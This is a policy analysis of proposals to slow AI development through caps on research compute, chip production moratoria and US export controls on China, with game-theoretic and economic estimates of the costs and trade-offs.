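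In November, two members of the same group published a simpler plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which would cap the share of compute each company uses to make AI more capable. Their example company uses about two-thirds of its compute for this. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the extra year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

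A great advantage of this kind of cap is that it can start quickly, without waiting for old chips to wear out or fabs to close. The company can also earn money by serving customers with the freed chips. But the cap weakens as the company buys more chips. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, then after about 19 months 15% of its compute will equal two-thirds of what it had at the start. The regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage, or someone would have to limit the supply of chips.

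### How companies could cheat

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) objects that input limits, including caps on research compute, "seem fairly easy to game". He thinks they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on. He would combine them, in sequence, with safety standards that companies must meet before continuing, and with direct limits on how fast capabilities may advance.

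A company could get around a cap by describing capability research as product development, renting computers that the auditor doesn't know about, or training new models on the answers its existing models give to customers. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) regards hidden computers as a problem for almost any pacing plan, since a company could use them to break any other rule too.

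Larsen and Dean propose that companies record every job that runs on their chips, including who started it and how much computing time and which data it used. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into categories. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capability research. An independent auditor would check the results.

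In a supplement on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that this basic method would not withstand companies' attempts to cheat. They believe that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company capped at 15% might be using 21%. That would still be a large cut from two-thirds, so the cap would have some value even with some cheating.

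Distinguishing capability research from other work is just as important as the auditing. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies change or relabel their projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss actual capability research. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but companies would then have no incentive to shift compute to safety research, so they look for work that can safely be exempted.

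Their approach answers part of Leicht's objection, because a strict definition leaves companies less to argue about. But it doesn't help auditors find chips they don't know about, and auditors need to know how many chips a company has before they can check what percentage it uses for research. So even plans that don't restrict hardware need some way to track it.

Cheating is much harder when the limit applies to chip production, because a closed fab makes no new chips whose use could be misreported. Companies could still use their existing chips more efficiently, but all of them could do this, and it would not require deceiving an auditor.

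### Waiting periods and voluntary delays

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports slower progress but opposes a pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies, common limits on progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a lot about alignment from them, unlike the models of 2023, when people first proposed a pause.

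In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips, but his plan doesn't limit how many chips American companies buy. It includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. His November essay adds principles for legislation.

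Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying in the November essay that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He calls this a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project used its model to estimate what these measures would achieve. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) provides most of the figures in the table, and the last is Larsen and Dean's estimate for their cap. The waiting periods would apply to every new model, and the milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

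| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on capability research | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

Postponing a training run does very little to slow AI because the rest of the research continues. When the run starts, the company has better methods and makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even a week's delay to AI progress would be short compared with the six weeks that Anthropic gave up.

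The waiting period works better because it makes companies do research with weaker AIs for longer. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap on research compute about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows progress immediately and the waiting period has more lasting benefits.

All these estimates come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, and its model relies on many guesses. But the ranking is plausible, because measures that slow research throughout a company should have a larger effect than delaying a single training run.

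OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested limiting AI models by their results, such as pretraining loss and other measurements, rather than by inputs. Companies would agree on a series of levels and would not go past each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan supports working on shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap, since a limit based on loss alone would have allowed nearly all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

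Another weakness of voluntary slowdowns is that companies can end them whenever they like. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier round of temporary slowdowns that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

### The danger of controlling the chips

Whoever decides who can use the world's AI chips will have a great deal of power. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the governments of the United States and China would hold most of it. They would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. The vetoes would protect the two governments from each other, but other countries would have no protection from decisions they both supported. Countries outside the treaty could not own AI chips capable of contributing to superintelligence, and governments inside it would gain new powers to inspect data centers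 and track researchers. A government could abuse those powers to help friendly companies or spy on critics.

Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan could help authoritarian governments but think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities, control exports and restrict the publication of nuclear research. Shared control, narrow legal powers and openness about how officials use them would reduce the danger of abuse.

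Their comparison with a company-controlled superintelligence doesn't fit easily with the rest of their case. They expect superintelligence to escape human control, so its owners would not rule anyone. The comparison is aimed at people who think the technology can probably be controlled, and it is a good reply to them if a single company gets far ahead. It is much weaker if several companies and countries stay close together and their AI systems keep one another in check. Someone who expects such a balance could reasonably see the treaty as the larger threat to freedom.

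How much power governments would need also depends on what the rules restrict. A production moratorium would require them to watch a few dozen factories, without examining anyone's research or data. But it would favour whoever already owns chips. Since most of the world's recent AI compute has gone to the United States, a moratorium would preserve an American advantage and keep newcomers out.

Compute rationing has less of this problem. If companies have to use most of their chips to serve customers, more people get access to advanced AI. Westover and Sheffield count this as a benefit because it spreads power. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that rules based on judgments of risk are easier to abuse, because a hostile government could declare any company it disliked too dangerous.

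Barnett and colleagues add that controls will have to be more intrusive if governments wait until someone has built dangerous AI. This is a strong argument for acting while training still takes thousands of chips. A state that can prevent dangerous AI by supervising large data centers has much less excuse to search people's homes for graphics cards.

### What only a limit on chips can do

A limit on how chips are used can fail very quickly. A data center with 100,000 H100s could perform the treaty's maximum of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about nine hours and could repeat the training of one of Anthropic's 2026 models within weeks. If a government decided to break the treaty, others might have only days or weeks to respond.

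Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries had dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give a longer warning of a breach than limits on use can. They decided against dismantling because they wanted a treaty that governments might accept and that let people keep using existing AI. Closing the factories while leaving the chips in place would add little warning, but it would limit how much computing power anyone who broke the treaty could use.

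Limits on chip production also keep other limits effective for longer. If a company's chips keep multiplying, a 15% cap on research compute loses much of its effect within two years, and inspectors have more chips to track every year. Even an imperfect cap on production would ease both problems.

Slowing chip improvement helps much less, because better methods cut the number of chips a secret project needs much faster than better chips do. A freeze on chip research would be a useful addition to a long treaty, but it would not work well in place of one.

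For the next year or two, limits on chip use are clearly better than limits on production. Governments can apply them to chips that are already running, exempt safety research, and relax them gradually if they turn out to be unnecessary. Larsen and Dean's cap would cause a delay of about a year, roughly what the AI Futures model predicts from halting all growth in compute when the Automated Coder is just over a year away. A cap on chip production becomes worthwhile if the slowdown has to last much longer than that, or if governments don't trust one another enough to rely on inspections inside data centers.

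## Chip export controls and the geopolitical costs

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to stop China from buying the best AI chips and from making its own. No government has come closer to deliberately holding back computer hardware, but American officials want to slow one rival while chips keep improving and American companies keep buying them. The controls are therefore evidence of how well a government can restrict hardware and how AI developers respond to a shortage, but not of what would happen if every country faced a shortage at once.

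### From banned chips to rented ones

The earliest controls covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies such as Huawei, which the US Commerce Department put on a restricted list in 2019. In October 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the department began restricting all chips above certain technical limits. Nvidia then sold China weaker chips that stayed within the limits. The department banned one of these, the H800, in October 2023, and began requiring licences for another, the H20, in April 2025.

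The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In July the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, and China responded by restricting imports of the chip.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. Exporters must show that the computing power they send to China will not exceed half of what goes to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Federal Register notice also requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment.

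Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. In May 2026, the department confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need a license to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But they could generally still rent computing power from a foreign-owned data center.

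A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap. It covers data centers anywhere that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to such a data center needs a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already have large Chinese customers must get a licence within 90 days. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

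The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100s. Running at 30% of their top speed, that many chips would take about 14 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so nobody could train one of the largest models with computing power just below the threshold. A company might try to rent a little computing power from each of many data centers, but the rule counts data centers together if they are linked to work as one.

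### How far behind China's hardware is

China's 10% share of the world's recent AI compute includes chips that it makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and falling. Smuggled chips probably made up about 3% of the world's stock, which could explain most of the difference between the two figures.

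The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Worldwide capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate China has about as much compute as the United States had two years ago. Some of the gap would exist without export controls. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so they could not have matched American spending.

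The controls on chipmaking machines have had a clearer effect. China cannot buy EUV lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects its leading chipmaker, SMIC, to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

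China is also short of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei will probably make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so together they would provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. That output also depends on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's best 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributes a massive failure of the controls to poor checks at TSMC. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

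Price-performance is a measure of how much the controls have slowed hardware progress in the strict sense. Epoch AI's prices and specifications imply that Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar as Huawei's newest chip, which puts Huawei about three years behind at the recent improvement rate of 49% a year. But the two chips may offer equal memory speed per dollar, so Huawei is much closer on work that depends on memory, such as writing long answers.

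Smuggling has reduced the effect of the controls but not eliminated it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

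### Why the models are closer than the chips

Chinese AI models have stayed within about a year of American ones, even though China's chips are three or four years behind. In January 2025, Dario Amodei judged in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to matching American models that were seven to ten months older. In July 2026, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the gap was narrowing. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

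Chinese developers have made up for scarce chips partly by distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently become better at preventing this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say the improved prevention partly explains why the Chinese company Z.AI missed the planned November release of its next flagship model. The new limits on renting could push the release into 2027.

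Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, usually leaves six months between major releases. According to anonymous sources, it expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Doubling the gap would not necessarily halve the pace of progress, because each release could be a bigger improvement. It will also be hard to tell how much of any delay is due to chips, because the crackdown on distillation came at about the same time as the rule on renting.

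The gap between Chinese and American models probably understates how much a worldwide hardware slowdown would delay AI progress. Chinese companies can copy methods that work elsewhere and train their models on the outputs of better ones. If every developer were short of chips, no developer would be ahead for the others to copy.

Export controls can also give other developers more compute. After the November rule, data centers in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and The Business Times reports that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7% within a few weeks. The fall may have other causes, but it is what one would expect when a large group of customers has to leave the market.

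### Whether the controls work or backfire

Amodei's essay makes the best-known case that the controls work. It responds to the widespread view that DeepSeek's cheap, capable model had proved them useless. Amodei wrote that training costs had already been falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek was at best on that trend. He argued that companies respond to cheaper training by training better models for the same money, rather than by buying fewer chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI.

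Amodei thought China could hide purchases worth $1 billion, but not $10 billion or more, and that a million chips might be hard to smuggle. He has a commercial interest in the controls because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but his view has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's central estimate is about 470,000 smuggled chips, though the top of its range is slightly above a million.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) warns that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently, and that they reduce American companies' sales. Others worry that the controls create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

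The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, answers that China would create demand for Huawei's chips whatever the United States did, and that Huawei can't make enough of them without foreign machines. China's restrictions on H20 imports support the first claim, since Chinese companies had been buying those American chips in large numbers. Lifting the controls would also immediately give China a great deal of computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

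The argument about efficient methods is harder to dismiss. Z.AI says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Chinese researchers "incredibly inventive" with limited computing power. Such methods could raise existential risk by spreading abroad, even if they never help China overtake the United States.

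But it isn't clear that scarcity caused these inventions. Amodei noted that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, within a factor of two or three of what the big American companies had, and he denied that the controls were its main reason to innovate. American developers have also found better methods very quickly while their supply of hardware was growing. The controls have clearly reduced China's computing power and probably delayed its models by several months. Any extra push towards efficient methods is too small to see in the evidence so far.

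### What a country risks by holding back

A country that slows its own hardware progress may lose its lead, and how soon depends on whether that lead is in chips or in models. If the United States froze its chip stock and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in almost three years. It would probably take longer, because China can't make or import enough chips to double its stock every year. If the United States stopped improving its models, China would catch up in less than a year at its current pace.

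The essay *America First* argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model, so it might be able to slow down without waiting for China to agree. This is plausible for a few months. It might work for somewhat longer if Chinese companies still rely on distillation, because they would have no newer American models to learn from. But the American government would have to know that no Chinese company was about to find a major improvement in method, and it can't know that.

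A worldwide limit could also change the balance of power, depending on how governments designed it. If they banned any chip better than today's best, Nvidia would have to stop improving its chips while Huawei could continue until it caught up, so the United States would lose most of its advantage in chip quality. If they instead banned all improvement, Huawei would stay years behind permanently. China would prefer the first rule and the United States the second, and they would have to settle this before they could agree to slow down.

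Military demand for chips makes this bargaining harder. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes Joseph Lieberman's warning, in a 2003 report on the American chip industry, that a government-owned fab for military chips would probably be "both expensive and ineffective". The Pentagon relied on commercial companies for advances and lower costs. So a limit on commercial chips would eventually affect weapons and intelligence work, and an exemption for military chips would require governments to keep advanced fabs running.

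In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, argued to the US Senate for stricter export controls. He said that China's manufacturing and defence industry is more than twice as large as America's, and that China can build over 200 times as many ships. But the same figures suggest that the United States would lose more than China if chips stopped improving, because it depends more on better technology to make up for having fewer factories and shipyards.

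Export controls can also provoke retaliation. On 29 September 2025, the United States issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, China restricted exports of rare earths and permanent magnets, which manufacturers need for products from cars to missiles. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended its restrictions and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* describes. China had forced the United States to back down within about six weeks. It would have even more reason to restrict these exports if the United States and its allies tried to impose a general limit on chips without its consent.

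### Taiwan

Many people believe that Taiwan's dominance of advanced chipmaking is a "silicon shield" that deters China from invading, because an invasion would cut off chips that China needs too. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that export controls may be weakening this deterrent, because China has less reason to protect factories whose best chips it can't buy.

Taiwan's chip industry still gives China a reason not to invade. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to disruptions in chip supply, because its factories put so many ordinary chips into other products. An invasion would hurt Chinese industry badly even if Chinese AI companies no longer depended on Taiwan.

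A war could, however, help China relative to the United States in AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, predicts that fighting would destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry, that China would gain little of its expertise, and that fabs in mainland China would suffer less. American companies would lose most of their supply of new chips, while Huawei could still get chips. A government that believed it was losing a decisive race in AI might see this as a reason to attack.

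A war would also delay AI by slowing hardware progress very abruptly, but the governments fighting it would have less time for safety and no reason to trust inspectors from the other side. War would therefore be a very poor substitute for an agreement, even for someone who cares only about AI risk.

A negotiated cap on chip production would affect Taiwan differently from export controls. It would reduce the rewards of capturing Taiwan's fabs and slow the AI race that might tempt China to destroy them. But Taiwan would lose part of its main industry and part of its value to its protectors. If the agreement closed the leading fabs completely, Taiwan would lose its "silicon shield", the protection it gets from other countries' dependence on its chips. Taiwan would have good reason to demand security guarantees, which China would be very unlikely to accept.

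### Would China agree?

Branwen thought in 2012 that China was very unlikely to join any plan to slow Moore's law, and gave five reasons in *Slowing Moore's Law*.

Branwen argued that the Chinese government would oppose anything that threatened economic growth, its chief goal. This is still a reason against a chip limit, but a less absolute one than Branwen supposed, because the government restricted H20 imports, accepting less computing power now in the hope of a stronger chip industry later.

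Branwen also expected corruption and powerful businesses to defeat an agreement, because fabs represent so much capital. Chip companies have since become more important to the government because they are its best hope of escaping American controls. Limiting them would now mean giving up a national strategy as well as upsetting a few rich owners.

Distrust of international agreements was another obstacle. Branwen believed that Chinese leaders saw such agreements as part of a system stacked against their country. On chips, four years of American controls have given them strong evidence for this view. Even so, China has become more willing to discuss AI. Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress urged them to start securing more time for safety work. Afterwards, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according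 to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary claimed they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026), but no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Nothing reported from either meeting would limit chips, and the United States issued its rule on remote computing just as Trump was leaving for the November trip (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

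Branwen also predicted that China would feel entitled to do whatever the West had done while it was developing. This objection is stronger now because the United States has seven times as much AI compute as China. A cap at current levels would require China to accept permanent inferiority in a technology both governments consider vital.

The last reason, which Branwen called speculative, was that Chinese people might be more comfortable with robots and so less worried about AI. This reason has held up the least well. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations over the past four years, including mandatory registration and testing of models. These rules mostly address dangers other than extinction, and they have not slowed innovation dramatically, but they show that the government has some concern about what AI might do.

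Branwen's conclusion still looks right for limits on chips, though mainly because of China's rivalry with the United States. China's refusal would matter less than Branwen feared, at least for a while. A Chinese chip designer had predicted that his country would match the leading manufacturers by 2031, which would have put advanced fabs beyond American pressure. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The countries that control EUV machines and advanced memory can therefore keep slowing the improvement of Chinese chips without China's agreement, but they can't stop China from making large numbers of the chips it already knows how to make.

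### When mutual restraint is stable

According to Lawfare, countries in the AI race believe that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance and that the country in second place could face annihilation in a war. A simple game shows why these stakes make restraint difficult. Two countries each decide whether to limit their AI hardware or keep building. Each cell gives country A's payoff and then country B's, on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 4.

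| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by building, whatever the other does. By building, country A gets 4 instead of 3 if country B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. So both build and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back.

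The result can change if both governments fear AI itself. Suppose they believe that if either of them builds, there is a probability *x* of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0. Building while the other restrains is then worth 4 × (1 − *x*), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if *x* is above 25%. Mutual restraint becomes stable because neither country gains by abandoning it. A race is also stable, since a country that restrains alone still gets 0, so each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

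Verification can make restraint stable even if neither government fears AI. Let *d* be the probability that inspectors discover a secret build-up in time for the other country to respond by building too. A cheater gets 1 if discovered in time and 4 otherwise, so cheating while the other country keeps its word is worth 4 − 3*d* on average. If *d* is above one-third, this is less than the 3 each country gets when both show restraint.

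Better inspections also reduce the need for trust, because a country that complies is less likely to fall behind one that cheats. If *p* is the probability that the other country complies, complying is worth 3*p* + *d*(1 − *p*), while cheating is worth (4 − 3*d*)*p* + (1 − *p*). The table shows how large *p* must be for complying to be the better choice.

| Chance of discovering cheating in time | Value of cheating on a country that complies | Trust needed |
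|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | No amount is enough |
| 33% | 3 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 50% |
| 75% | 1.75 | 17% |
| 90% | 1.3 | 6% |

With reliable inspections, countries that deeply distrust each other could still rationally cooperate. The exact thresholds depend on the invented payoffs, and if governments valued victory much more, they would need better inspections.

Chip smuggling suggests that limits on who owns chips might not meet even the lowest threshold. Epoch AI's smuggling model assumes that about 25% of the diversion has been discovered (plausible range 10% to 80%). At 25%, cheating in this game is worth 3.25, more than complying. A treaty could do better, because a government that wanted a decisive lead would have to hide many more chips than a smuggler does, and inspectors would have more powers than journalists and customs officers. A limit on new fabs would do better still, because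 fabs are much harder to hide.

Rivals can test inspection methods before they agree on limits. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), the United States and the Soviet Union did this during the Cold War in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them make progress on arms control.

The United States and China are not as evenly matched as A and B. The United States is more likely to win a race, so it gives up more by stopping, and China has more to gain from an agreement that does not lock it into second place. Export controls make it safer for the United States to hold back alone, because China could not catch up quickly in hardware, but they also make China more suspicious of any American proposal to limit chips. The United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, but it would have to relax them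 gradually, because a few million H200s would remove much of the lead that made the offer safe.

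## What slower hardware would cost the economy

Slowing chip progress would make computing more expensive for people everywhere, even if the major powers agreed to it. Economists have measured the contribution of cheaper computing to American productivity since the 1970s, and it is large for the small group of industries involved. The cost of a future slowdown is harder to estimate, because AI now accounts for much of the world's chip spending and may prove far more valuable than earlier uses of computers.

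### Chips in the productivity statistics

Labour productivity is the value of what people produce in an hour of work, and in the long run it largely determines how fast living standards rise. Economists use a method called growth accounting to divide its growth into parts:

growth in output per hour = contribution of extra capital + contribution of more skilled workers + growth in multifactor productivity

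Multifactor productivity is the growth that remains after counting capital and labour. It comes mostly from better technology and better organisation.

Better chips raise output per hour in two ways. Chipmakers become more productive because they turn the same resources into more computing. Other companies then buy more computing because it is cheaper, which gives each of their workers more capital.

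Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, applied the method to American businesses outside farming. They counted computers, software and communication equipment as information technology (IT). The table gives their results in percentage points a year.

| | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
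| Contribution of all IT | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| – from using it | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| – from producing it more efficiently | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| – from producing chips alone | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

IT supplied between 41% and 49% of productivity growth in each period, although IT-producing industries always made up less than 7% of business output. The bottom row understates chips' contribution because it leaves out the gains from using them. The figure for all IT overstates that contribution, since programmers would have improved their software even if hardware had not improved.

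The boom of the late 1990s comes closest to an experiment on how hardware progress affects the economy. Chip prices fell by about 26% a year relative to other business prices until 1995, by 43% a year from then until 2004, and by 26% a year after that. Productivity growth doubled when the price decline sped up and halved when it slowed. Research in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) found that investment added almost a percentage point to growth after 1995, and that IT accounted for more than half of that.

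But about half of the acceleration came from a sudden improvement in multifactor productivity in industries that don't produce IT. Growth accounting can't show whether cheap computing helped those industries reorganise or the timing was a coincidence. If cheap computing did help, chips contributed much more to the acceleration than the table shows.

Power Systems Design, an electronics trade publication, reports a much higher estimate, in which Moore's law added a full percentage point to economic growth every year from 1995 to 2011, counting indirect effects. Byrne and colleagues' figures for the contribution of all IT average about 1.1 points over those years. So the higher estimate can be right only if the indirect benefits were large or software contributed very little by itself.

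Byrne and colleagues also projected that productivity growth would rise from 1.80% to 2.47% a year if chip prices fell six percentage points a year faster than expected and prices of other IT fell somewhat faster too. However, 0.27 points of that 0.67-point gain come directly from an assumption that faster IT progress would make the rest of the economy more innovative. The added innovation also encourages investment, which accounts for some of the rest. Someone who believes in this effect should expect a chip slowdown to be very expensive.

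### How a small slowdown adds up

A modest slowdown in hardware progress makes a large difference after a decade. Suppose price-performance improves by 20% a year instead of 40%. After ten years, a dollar buys 6.2 times as much computing as it does today, instead of 28.9 times. Computing is then about 4.7 times as expensive as it would have been without the slowdown, though still much cheaper than it is now.

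| Years | Cost of computing relative to the old trend, if improvement slows to 1.2× a year | If improvement stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 3 | 1.6× | 2.7× |
| 5 | 2.2× | 5.4× |
| 10 | 4.7× | 29× |
| 20 | 22× | 837× |

The loss sounds smaller when measured in time. After ten years of slower progress, computing would cost what it would have cost after about five and a half years without the slowdown.

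The growth-accounting figures allow a rough estimate of how slower hardware progress would affect the whole economy. Slowing from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold removes 46% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, and the next table assumes that hardware's contribution to productivity falls by the same percentage.

| What slows down | Growth lost each year | Output per hour after ten years |
|---|---|---|
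| Gains in chipmaking alone, at the 2004–2012 rate | 0.06 points | 0.6% lower |
| All of IT's contribution, at the 2004–2012 rate | 0.29 points | 2.9% lower |
| All of IT's contribution, at the 1995–2004 rate | 0.69 points | 6.6% lower |

The middle row is a reasonable starting point for the United States. In an economy of about $30 trillion, its 2.9% loss is nearly $900 billion a year by the tenth year. Americans would still get richer, with output per hour rising by about 16% over the decade instead of the roughly 20% implied by Byrne and colleagues' baseline growth of 1.8% a year.

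None of these figures includes the effects of AI that can do most people's jobs. If slower chips delayed such AI, the lost output could be many times larger. But supporters of a slowdown think this same AI might cause a catastrophe, so the cost would be highest where they expect the greatest benefit.

### Weather forecasts, oil wells and proteins

National statistics include little about what people do with extra computing power. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure this directly in five fields. For each field, they collected records of how much computing power people had used and how good the results were, then estimated how the two were related.

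| Field | Data points | Effect of ten times as much computing | Variation in results that computing explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 31 | 242 more rating points | 88% |
| Go programs | 104 | 246 more rating points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| BP's offshore exploration for oil | 33 | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |
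| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 5 | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% |

In all five fields, people needed exponentially more computing to make steady progress. In weather forecasting, each improvement takes ten times as much computing as the previous improvement of the same size. Falling chip prices have made this affordable. If a dollar bought 4.7 times less computing, a forecaster would need 4.7 times the budget to buy the same amount.

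The data on weather are the most useful. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which produces the official American forecasts, cut the average error in its three-day temperature forecasts from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Thompson and colleagues estimate that a 4.7-fold loss of computing would make those forecasts worse by about 0.22 degrees. At the rate NOAA's computing power has grown, that loss equals less than four years of progress. Weather forecasts are worth roughly $31.5 billion a year to Americans, so even a small loss of accuracy matters, but it would not be a disaster.

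The percentages in the last column are easy to misread because computing power and forecasting skill both rose for decades, and any two things that rise steadily will be closely correlated. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers have tested the connection directly. Before NOAA buys a faster computer, for example, it can run a one-hour calculation for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. These tests are good evidence that extra computing helps, but weaker evidence for how much of the progress it explains, especially since Thompson and colleagues also credit computing with the new algorithms needed to exploit it.

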